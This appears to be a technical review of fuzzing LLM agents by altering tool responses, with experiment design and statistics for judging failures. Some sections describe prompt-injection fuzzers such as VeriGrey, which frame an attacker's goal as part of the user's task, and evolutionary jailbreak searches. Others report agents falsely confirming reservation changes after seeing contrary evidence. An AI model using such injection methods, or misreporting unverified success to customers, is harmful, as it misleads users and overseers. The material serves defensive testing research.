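| Prompt | False answers adopted: search | False answers adopted: summaries | False answers adopted: code | Accuracy with correct search results |
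|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

Telling agents to compare reduced adoption of false results most for searches and summaries, but it also made agents distrust some correct results. Telling them to verify didn't have this side effect, but it lowered adoption of false search results by only 5.4 percentage points. Verification had little chance to help with searches, because Yang and colleagues fixed one false answer for each question, so a second search would probably have returned it again. A test of verification should include at least one source that gives the right answer.

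Reliability labels had a similarly small effect. Agents adopted 70.3% of the false answers when search results were labeled "Low", compared with 74.9% for "High" and 75.4% without a label. Part of the drop came from GPT-OSS-20B, which adopted fewer false answers with every label, even "High". The instruction to consider the labels may have made it more cautious regardless of the label.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a much larger effect for responses from 15 real APIs that look correct but don't answer the request. With a warning alone, 70.1% of answers were still wrong, because agents tended to give a number anyway. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", this fell to 18.2%, but allowing that answer without a warning had no effect. When the harness withheld the suspicious value, only 1.7% of answers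 were wrong.

The task itself can therefore cause some of the failures. If the user demands a price and the prompt doesn't let the agent refuse, a false price will nearly always produce a false answer. A fair test should let the agent say that it doesn't know.

### What can be compared

The figures from these studies aren't on the same scale. The 68.0% for web search is a failure rate, while the 37% for temporary errors is an upper limit on the rate of correct actions. The format tests report a ratio of two accuracies. The studies also use different tasks and mostly different models, so comparisons within a single study are more useful.

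*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) made one such comparison with six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each run of a multi-step task contained at most one fault. To create a false value, Kraishan changed a number by 20% to 60%, removed an item from a list or replaced a field. A language model judged whether the agent's next message treated the response as a problem. A program then checked whether the task ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model.

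| Fault | Agent noticed a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Error about a renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| False value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The three errors had different messages and required different responses from the agent, but agents noticed them almost equally often. Since agents notice nearly all of these errors, wording may mainly affect what they do about them.

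The missing tool did the most damage to the final state, while the false value was the hardest to notice. False values seem almost harmless in the last column because the program compared only the state of the simulated systems, which doesn't change when an agent reads a wrong price and reports it to the user. Even without a fault, two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so small differences in that column mean little.

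Zhu and colleagues' ToolMaze measures whether the agent recovers from the fault by retrying, finding another route or stopping when the task is impossible, which is closer to what users care about. Across nine models warned about faulty tools, the recovery rate was 81.4% for temporary visible errors and 27.7% for temporary faults in the content. When the faults were permanent, the rates were 38.1% for visible errors and 17.6% for faults in the content.

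ToolMaze's content faults, though, include missing required fields, which a schema check would catch, as well as irrelevant responses, impossible physical values and contradictions. Nearly all of them leave a clue, which a believable price of €120 would not, and the warning told agents to look for missing fields, unreasonable values and wrong types. This may be why the warning helped some models so much, while a general instruction to check each result made no difference in Kraishan's experiment.

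False values also spread further than errors. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents reused a value from a silently faulty tool in 42.2% of the follow-up steps (55.9% for GPT-5.4), but they never used the text of an error message as an argument in a later call.

Based on these comparisons, false but plausible values are the best choice for finding wrong answers that nobody notices, while permanent errors are better for finding tasks that an agent can't finish. Meaning-preserving format changes rank last on the present evidence, but their ranking is the least certain because no study has tested severe format changes and false values on the same tasks.

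### An experiment to rank the changes

A proper ranking would need the same tasks, models and harness for every kind of change. It would also need two strengths of each, because a severe format change might do more harm than an absurd false value. In the flight example, the conditions could be:

| Change | Weaker version | Stronger version | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format, same meaning | flightNumber | flt_no, with irrelevant fields | Decline to book at €180 |
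| Invalid data | Price as text | Currency missing | Interpret the price safely or check it |
| Temporary error | Message advises a retry | Status code only | Retry the search |
| Unusual but true | Different time zone | No flights, with the booking system changed to match | Report the facts correctly |
| False | Price of €1.20 | Price of €120 | Check a second source that gives €180 |

The test in the last row needs the second source. Without it, the agent could not discover that €120 is false, and the test would measure only whether the agent trusts its tools. The harness should also pass every response to the model or record which ones it blocks.

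An unaltered run for comparison brings the total to eleven conditions. Repeating the two error conditions with the message in a new user turn adds two more. A tester needs about 350 independent runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 30% and 40%.

*Bench2Robust* (2026) could supply the tasks. It already adds visible errors and silent corruptions to existing benchmarks, and its evaluation set has 402 retail tasks. Running each task once under thirteen conditions would take 5,226 runs per model. At two and a half minutes per run, this would take about nine days on one machine, or less with several runs in parallel.

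The oracle should compare each final answer with the known truth and sort it into correct answers, admitted failures and false answers. Kaynar and colleagues found that two language-model judges agreed much better when making this kind of comparison (kappa 0.91) than when classifying the agent's behaviour (0.58). The experiment would then produce one ranking by unfinished tasks and another by false answers. For an agent that makes bookings, it should also count wrong purchases, because a correct explanation afterwards doesn't reverse a payment.

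## How much feedback adds to the search

A tester also has to decide whether the fuzzer should learn from earlier runs. VeriGrey, SEFZ and U-Fuzz all use measurements from each run to choose what to mutate. But they also have carefully designed mutation operators, which may account for most of what they find. If so, a tester could drop the feedback and draw many inputs from a good operator.

Researchers usually measure how much feedback adds with an ablation, which means removing one part of a system and repeating the experiment with the rest unchanged. The drop in performance shows how much the complete system depends on that part. It doesn't show what the part would achieve alone, because two parts may work well only together.

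### VeriGrey without its parts

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey without its feedback and, separately, without its task-linked mutation, which presents the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task. They ran 97 searches with GPT-4.1 each time. The table gives the share of attack goals that succeeded. It also includes their baseline fuzzer, which has neither the feedback nor the mutation.

| Version | Easy goals | Medium goals | Hard goals | All goals |
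|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |
| No feedback | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
| No task-linked mutation | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% | 44.0% |
| Neither (baseline) | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 37.7% |

Task-linked mutation mattered more. Removing it cost 26.7 percentage points, compared with 11.1 for feedback. (Zhang and colleagues give the first loss as 25.8 points, which doesn't match their own success rates. One of the figures must be wrong, but the discrepancy is too small to change the ranking.)

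On hard goals, however, removing feedback halved the success rate, a drop of 21.7 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that their rule tends to favour texts that lead to long, complex sequences of tool calls, and hard goals usually take more steps.

Feedback and task-linked mutation appear to depend on each other. On hard goals, feedback alone raised success by 2.1 points over the baseline and task-linked mutation alone by 10.3, but both together raised it by 32.0. Feedback alone probably adds little because it can only pick out near misses, which the baseline's weaker mutation operator rarely produces. This comparison is rough because the baseline's mutation prompt may differ in other ways too.

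The ablation covers one model, with one search per task and no significance test. It may also understate the value of recording tool calls, because Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the model that writes the variants still received the failed run's tool calls in the version without feedback.

### SEFZ without its parts

Li and colleagues ran a similar ablation on 50 of their 402 skills. An episode in the table is the test of one request.

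| Version | Skills with a violation | Loss | Episodes to first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17 | | 5 |
| No record of earlier requests | 12 | 29% | 6.5 |
| Random choice of goals and operators | 11 | 35% | 9 |
| Fixed paraphrase templates in place of a language model | 8 | 53% | 14 |

The losses add up to more than 100%, so some skills must have needed at least two of the parts and been counted in more than one loss. If each part multiplied the yield by a fixed factor, removing all three would leave about 17 × (12/17) × (11/17) × (8/17) = 3.7 skills. Li and colleagues didn't test a version with all three removed.

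The SEFZ paper describes the 29% as the loss from removing goal-proximity feedback, but the version tested removed only part of that feedback. SEFZ normally shows the language model which earlier requests worked and how close each came to a violation. This version omitted that record but still used the closeness score to choose operators. The version that chose operators at random kept the record. No version removed the score completely, so its full value could be greater than either loss.

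The sample is also small. Even if the 12 skills were all among the original 17, a sign test on five losses and no gains would give p = 0.06. Under the same favourable assumption, the loss of nine skills without language-model mutation gives p = 0.004. The evidence that language-model mutation helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the record of earlier requests does.

Without its record, SEFZ kept pace with the complete version at first but then stalled at 12 skills, so the record mainly helped with the harder skills. The other ablation showed the same pattern.

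Feedback matters less when there are few strategies to choose from. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) fuzzes AI reviewers of scientific papers by rewriting the abstracts. Choosing the rewriting strategy at random worked almost as well as choosing it with feedback, because the list was short. A selector without feedback did much worse when it stuck to one locally good strategy.

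### When every attempt scores zero

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) reports an evolutionary search that made 900 queries to Claude Sonnet 5 over 20 generations without success. If such a search scores candidates only by success or failure, they all score zero, and the scores provide no basis for selecting among them.

When every attempt fails, AgentVigil's formula for choosing seeds gives each seed a score of zero, which leaves only the bonus for seeds that the fuzzer has rarely tried. The fuzzer therefore works through its seeds in turn, and feedback guides the last generation no more than the first. The 900 failures also don't prove that success is impossible. If the attempts were independent, the success rate could still be as high as 0.33%, at 95% confidence.

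*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with well-defended models in general and uses a graded signal from the model's neurons instead.

Even a graded signal helps only if variants inherit what made their parent promising. Keeping a near miss doesn't help if a language model rewrites it so freely that its variants are no closer to success than any other text. Changes that are too small can leave the search stuck. In *NAAMSE* (2026), a search that could only mutate kept altering the same low-scoring prompt, although every prompt had a numerical score. That test used one starting prompt and ten iterations, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

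### Generators written by coding agents

The strongest evidence against feedback comes from ordinary software. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram (2026) had a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 write input generators for seven Java libraries. The agent read each library's source code and had up to an hour, and each generator cost $8 to $13 on average. Vikram then ran each generator for three hours with coverage guidance and three hours without it, repeated this five times, and compared the results with those for human-written generators.

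Coverage guidance increased the number of branches reached by 40% on average with the human-written generators, and the gain was significant on all seven libraries. With the agent's generators, the average change ranged from −0.1% to +2.0%, depending on how much help the agent had received, and was never significant.

A library that decompresses files shows why. The human-written generator produced random bytes, so the fuzzer had to discover the file format through feedback, which more than tripled the number of branches reached. The agent's generator wrote valid compressed files from the start.

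Guidance also made no significant difference on a library that reads Java bytecode, even though the agent's generators were weak there. They reached 54% fewer branches than the human-written generator, and many of their inputs failed early in the parser.

The agent also used feedback before the measured runs began. It could run two-minute trials, inspect the inputs and revise its generator. In two of the three set-ups it also received a report on important branches that its inputs rarely reached, and coverage improved during 74% of those runs. The agent had thus already used feedback to write the generator, and giving the fuzzer more feedback added little.

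Good starting inputs had a similar effect in an older experiment. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) ran AFL on FFmpeg, a video-processing program, with and without coverage tracking. Starting from an empty file, the median run found 382.5 crashing inputs with tracking and none without it. Starting from a valid video, it found 102 with tracking and 5,000 without. The 5,000 may include many duplicates, since AFL uses coverage to recognise repeated crashes, but the fuzzer clearly didn't need feedback to find crashes when it started from a valid video.

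This suggests that a fuzzer for agents should build as much knowledge as possible into its mutations before the search starts. A coding agent could read a flight tool's schema, its documentation and the user's task, then write a generator of believable fares just below the user's limit. The fuzzer would then not need feedback to rule out responses that don't parse or implausible fares such as nine billion euros.

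Vikram's conclusion that guidance is largely unnecessary doesn't carry over as easily to testing agents. The generators produced roughly 17 to 595 inputs per second, or between 190,000 and 6.4 million in three hours. Random sampling at that scale has many chances to hit a rare case, while a tester with 100 runs of an agent has few. The coding agent could also read the condition guarding each branch, but the false prices a model will accept aren't written in any source code. Vikram also measured branches reached, not bugs found, and branch coverage is an even weaker guide to an agent's decisions than to bugs.

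VeriGrey's results even suggest the opposite, since feedback added more with the better operator. Difficulty may explain the difference, because task-linked mutation without feedback still failed on almost four-fifths of the hard goals, which left plenty of room for feedback to help.

### A comparison that could settle the question

A direct test would compare several feedback signals using the same operators and the same budget, and repeat every campaign. Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems in every evaluation. To compare fuzzers fairly, they recommend a relevant baseline, a varied set of programs, several kinds of seed, campaigns of at least 24 hours, and enough repetitions for a statistical test (they used 30). They also recommend counting distinct bugs wherever possible.

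Their experiments show how much these precautions matter. On one program, a single run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs, while a single run of AFLFast, a modified version, found about 800. Across 30 runs, however, AFLFast had the higher median, at about 1,250 compared with 400 for AFL. With different seeds on the same program, AFLFast was ahead after 6 hours but AFL was ahead after 24. On another program, AFL's duplicate check left 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs, but nine bug fixes eliminated nearly all of them.

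Many researchers still don't follow this advice. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers in *SoK* and found that researchers took "a sufficient number of trials" to mean anything from 3 to 20. Three is too few for the Mann-Whitney U test, which Klees and colleagues suggest for comparing the ranks of the results. Even if all three campaigns of one fuzzer beat all three of the other, the two-sided p-value is 0.1.

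Repeating the search is at least as important when a language model writes the variants. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) ran one model-driven search five times on a hard task in another field. Two runs reached success rates of 76% and 69%, while the other three stayed below 10%, so a single run could have made the method look either effective or nearly useless.

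Meng and colleagues come closest to the comparison needed for agents. They gave U-Fuzz and its rivals equal budgets and did not use the record of which tests had failed to guide the search. They also removed operators and signals separately, and found that each operator's value varied between memory systems. But they changed requests and stored facts, not tool responses.

For tool responses, the experiment could cross four signals with two operators:

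| Signal | What the fuzzer keeps |
|---|---|
| None | Variants chosen at random |
| Success | Variants that caused a failure |
| Tool calls | Variants that produced a new sequence |
| Closeness | Variants that came nearer to a specified failure |

One operator would only reword a response, and the other would adapt it to the user's task. The random version should keep about as many variants as the others. VeriGrey's version without feedback kept every variant, so the ablation changed both the size of the pool and how the fuzzer filled it.

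The budget should count every run of the agent and every call to a model that writes or judges variants. Otherwise a fuzzer like SEFZ, which runs each request three times, would get three times as many runs for the same number of requests. Testers should also rerun each apparent failure, discard those that don't recur, and group the rest by cause.

Schloegel and colleagues summarise guidelines that call for at least ten programs and ten repetitions. With ten user tasks in place of programs, eight versions of the fuzzer, ten repetitions and 100 runs per campaign, the experiment would take 80,000 runs. At two and a half minutes each, that is about 139 days on one machine or a week on twenty.

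The tasks should include false data as well as planted instructions, because feedback from new tool-call sequences may help only with planted instructions. If random selection finds as many distinct failures as the best feedback signal, testers should work on better operators. If the signals outperform random selection mainly on hard tasks and with the stronger operator, as VeriGrey's figures suggest, testers need both feedback and better operators.

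## What a provoked failure shows

A fuzzing campaign produces a list of altered responses after which an agent failed. This list is not a reliable record of the agent's mistakes, because some of the failures would have happened without the alteration, and in others the agent had no way to discover that the data were false. Researchers disagree about how much a tester must rule out before blaming the agent.

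### Failures that would have happened anyway

Suppose an agent fails a task 10% of the time even when every tool works. A fuzzer that tries 100 harmless mutants once each will then report about ten failures, none of which the mutants caused.

Agents often vary more than this. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three coding models ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, in each combination of two harnesses and two temperatures, for 60,000 runs in all. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so on about 37% of the tasks it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

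Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, Qwen3-32B, another of the models, produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Some systems vary less from run to run. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) repeats clean runs five times on 20 tasks and reports a median difference of zero in the structure of the runs. In contrast, *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on another. A tester therefore has to measure the variation for each agent and task.

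The number of runs needed to compare a clean failure rate p₁ with a mutated one p₂ is roughly

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p is the average of the two rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For rates of 10% and 30%, n is 62 runs per condition. For 10% and 20%, it is about 200.

All mutants of a task can share the same clean runs, but testing 100 mutants 62 times each would still take about eleven days at two and a half minutes per run. Even then, two or three harmless mutants would probably look harmful by chance.

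Trying every mutant once and repeating only those that fail takes fewer runs than repeating them all. Suppose the tester reruns each of the ten failures five times and keeps a mutant if it fails at least three of the new runs. The original failure doesn't count, because it is the reason the tester selected the mutant. A harmless mutant then has a 0.9% chance of surviving, and one that makes the agent fail 80% of the time has a 94% chance. A mutant with a 30% failure rate has only a 16% chance, so this method misses most weak effects.

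Bhardwaj recommends a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To decide between failure rates of 10% and 30%, the tester adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 to a running total after each failure and ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 after each success. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss, the mutant counts as harmful once the total reaches 2.77 and as harmless once it falls to −1.56. Three failures in a row are enough to call the mutant harmful, and seven successes in a row are enough to call it harmless. If the budget runs out before the total reaches either threshold, the result is inconclusive. Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%.

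### Comparing clean and mutated runs

Tasks differ in difficulty, so testers often pair each mutated run with a clean run of the same task. In AgentPerturb, Xu and colleagues ran each version of a task once and attributed any difference within a pair to the mutation. That conclusion is too strong, because the two runs can differ by chance. If an agent solves a task half the time whatever the tools return, it will succeed on the clean run and fail on the mutated one in about a quarter of the pairs. Another quarter will show the reverse, so a tester should count both kinds of pair and subtract one count from the other.

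The details of a failure can help show whether the altered response contributed to it. In 13 of the 30 failures that Xu and colleagues audited, the agent accepted a corrupted value and used it in its later reasoning and its answer, which is good evidence that the alteration contributed. Other failures involved faulty code or a forgotten requirement, which also occur in clean runs.

Pairing would work better if the two runs were identical until the altered response arrived. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs usually diverge within the first 1% of their length, so ordinary pairs rarely are. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a system built by Luan, Yu and colleagues that records every model and tool response. It then restarts the agents and replays the recorded responses to them up to a chosen point, after which the model and tools respond live again.

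They tried it on 536 failures of three multi-agent systems. When they reran the task at temperature zero, the same failure recurred in 68.0% of runs, and only 41.4% of the failures recurred in all three reruns. Replaying the recorded history raised these figures to 80.8% and 52.4%. Complete reruns solved at most 6.9% of the tasks within three attempts, so most of the runs that didn't repeat the original failure must have failed in a different way. A tester who checks whether a failure recurs therefore has to decide whether any failure counts or only the same one.

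Luan and colleagues use replay to test repairs, but a fuzzer could use it to test mutations. It would replay a run up to a flight search, continue several times with the true price and several times with a false one, and compare the results. This requires resetting the booking system to its earlier state each time.

Replaying a complete run helps developers test a repair to the harness. *Chronicle* (2026) reproduces each of six recorded failures identically in 20 repetitions, without calling a model. A replay can't show how often the model would make the same decision again, because the decision is part of the recording.

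### Runs in which no fault fired

A tester also has to confirm that the agent received the altered response. In the MCP-Injector experiment, 55 of the 450 runs with fault injection enabled contained no fault. In 29 of them the agent made no tool call, and in the other 26 the proxy selected an intermittent fault that never occurred. Excluding all 55 runs raises the measured drop in the task-completion score from 60% to 67%.

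| Runs | Number | Score without faults | Score with fault injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fault | 395 | 8.15 | 2.72 |
| No fault | 55 | 7.61 | 6.93 |

The 60% measures the effect of putting an agent behind a faulty proxy, whether or not it uses its tools, while the 67% measures the drop in runs that met a fault. The second comparison is less controlled because the agent's behaviour helps determine which runs are included. Iannillo and colleagues warn that the 55 runs are not a randomised control group. Even the matching runs without faults had lower scores.

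In some of these runs, the agent also looks more robust than it is. In 17 of the 29 runs without a tool call, the agent gave a plausible answer from memory. One agent converted units this way and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. An agent that ignores its tools can't be misled by them, but it will miss any information that only the tools provide. A fuzzer should therefore log whether each mutation reached the agent and report results with and without the runs where it didn't.

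### Whether the agent could have known

Even if a mutation reliably causes a failure, the agent may not have made a mistake. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a customer asks an airline agent to change a reservation. The tester suppresses the update, but the tool still reports success. The agent could discover the problem by looking up the reservation, which hasn't changed.

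In one run, the agent falsely tells the customer that the flight has been changed and looks up the reservation only afterwards. In another, it looks up the reservation first and still makes the same claim. Both runs count as failures, but in the second the agent also disregarded evidence it already had.

To separate such cases, He and colleagues define adoption as at least one message or action that treats the false value, or something derived from it, as true. Using the value only to check it doesn't count. They then define valid counterevidence, which has to meet five conditions:

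- Its source is at least as authoritative as the source of the false value.
- It concerns the same reservation, order or other item.
- It concerns the same state or request. A reservation record from before the attempted change, for example, can't show whether the change worked.
- The tester's alteration hasn't made it agree with the false value.
- Together with what the agent knows about the task and its tools, it is enough to contradict the false value.

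The last condition excludes knowledge that only the tester has, and information that is related to the changed value but doesn't contradict it. Suppose the tester changes the option listed for an item in a customer's order. A product record shows which options exist, but it contradicts the changed order only once the agent can tell which variant the customer bought.

T_E is the point in a run when the agent has received all the counterevidence it needs, and T_S is the point when it first uses the affected fact, correctly or not. Merely retrieving the fact in a lookup doesn't count as using it. The evidence is in time if T_E comes before T_S and late if T_E comes after. If the evidence never arrives, T_E is infinite.

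He et al. included a case only if they could show that an agent with ordinary permissions could get the counterevidence before needing the fact. So an agent that never saw the counterevidence in these tests had missed a chance to find it.

### Four faults and 1,191 runs

SSCBench uses simulated retail and airline tasks from τ-bench and four mutation operators:

- ReturnDate moves the return date of a trip earlier. The outbound flight in the same response contradicts it, since nobody can return before leaving.
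- PaySource changes the type of payment, such as credit card or gift card, but leaves the payment identifier intact.
- ItemOption changes the option listed for an ordered item. The agent may need to look up the product to notice.
- WriteEffect suppresses an update and reports success, as in the airline example.

There were 30 cases for each operator and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. A model received a faulty version of a task only after solving the clean version. Three models attempted each case three times and the other two once, which gave 1,191 runs with a fault. The table uses only the first attempt:

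| Operator | Evidence before first use | Evidence after first use | No evidence seen | Runs that adopted the false value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
| PaySource | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
| ItemOption | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
| WriteEffect | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

(The last column for ItemOption leaves out control cases.)

With WriteEffect, agents adopted the false report of success in 101 runs. In only 17 of these did they see that the reservation hadn't changed before they first relied on the report. They saw it afterwards in 27 and never saw it in 57. Counting runs where agents didn't adopt the report, the evidence arrived in time in 57 runs (not the same 57). The adoption rate in those runs is 30% (17 of 57), compared with 72% overall.

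This doesn't prove that seeing the evidence lowers adoption by that much. Agents choose whether to look up the reservation, and those that do may be more careful in other ways. He and colleagues therefore call the comparison descriptive, not causal.

GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its WriteEffect runs and adopted the false report once, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it and adopted the report in all 30. DeepSeek's runs show that it didn't check the reservation, but not how it would have weighed the evidence if it had.

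ReturnDate provides the strongest evidence against the agents. They could have detected the contradiction from the response itself, without another tool call, but they adopted the impossible date every time.

An agent that adopts a false report may still correct itself later in the run and spare the customer a missed flight. In 17 WriteEffect runs, the agent had the evidence in time but adopted the false report anyway, and in 14 of these it still endorsed the report at the end. In the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer endorsed the report at the end of 26.

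Chance also affects when an agent sees the evidence. Among 89 combinations of model and case with usable repeated runs, 11 switched between timely, late and missing evidence. A tester therefore has to check in each run whether the agent saw the evidence.

### How well a program can recover these events

People can't read every run of a fuzzing campaign, so He and colleagues tested whether programs could do it. Three reviewers labelled 120 faulty runs, and a fourth settled their disagreements. The table compares five of the automated methods with these labels. F1 combines the share of reported adoptions that were real with the share of real adoptions that the method found, and its maximum is 1.

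| Method | F1 for adoption | Runs without adoption wrongly flagged | First reliance on the false value located exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check | 0 | 0 of 32 | 0% |
| Language-model judge | 0.64 | 15 of 22 | 34% |
| Judge told about the fault and its counterevidence | 0.82 | 16 of 20 | 49% |
| AgentRx, a failure-diagnosis tool, adapted to the task | 0.82 | 16 of 30 | 51% |
| Rules learned from clean databases | 0.77 | 29 of 32 | 0% |

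The totals in the third column differ because some methods gave no verdict on some runs. The schema check found nothing because the false values had a valid format.

An F1 of 0.82 is slightly worse than the 0.85 a program would score by labelling every run an adoption, since agents adopted the false value in 88 of the 120 runs. The methods mostly detected that something was wrong in a run, which was true of all 120, and often couldn't tell whether the agent had relied on the false value. The adapted AgentRx found at least 90% of the adoptions when counterevidence appeared in the run but only 9% when it didn't.

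A fuzzer's proxy can record exactly which value it changed and when the true value first reached the agent. But a simple text search for the false value would not distinguish an agent that relies on it from one that is checking it, so people should review a sample of the results.

### What follows for a fuzzer

When an agent accepts a false value that no tool could have contradicted, the failure shows a weakness in the environment rather than poor judgement. A fuzzer can create this situation by accident, as MCP-Injector does when a permanent fault corrupts every later lookup. A test of judgement needs a source that still returns the correct value, such as a checkout page that shows the real fare before the agent pays.

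Yang and colleagues assign blame differently, by counting the cases in which a false response replaces an answer the model could give without the tool. This works for general knowledge and arithmetic, but not for facts that no model can know from its training, such as whether an airline changed a reservation this morning.

A customer who misses a flight because an agent confirmed a change that never happened is no better off if the agent had no way to check. For users, the overall adoption rate is the relevant figure because it measures how often a false value gets through. He and colleagues accept it as a measure of how errors spread and object only when testers treat it as the rate at which agents ignore evidence.

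A fuzzer should therefore keep all of these failures and use the timing of the evidence to decide what needs fixing:

| Evidence available to the agent | What the failure exposes | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It arrived before the agent used the value | The agent overlooked or misjudged it | Change the model or its instructions |
| A tool could have provided it, but the agent didn't ask in time | The agent didn't verify the value | Have the harness require a check |
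| No tool could have provided it | The environment offers no way to verify the value | Add a second source or a confirmation step |

People may disagree about the middle row. Ordinary programs usually accept a report of success without checking it, and an agent that verified every action would need many more tool calls. It seems reasonable to expect a check before a large payment or a promise to a customer, but not after every minor update.

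The remedy may also lie outside the model even when the agent could have checked. In a paired WriteEffect test with four of the models, He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation after an update. Agents then reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and the evidence came too late in all 18. Adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. The models were the same in both versions, so a developer who blamed them for all 115 failures would overlook that the cue had prevented about a third of those failures.
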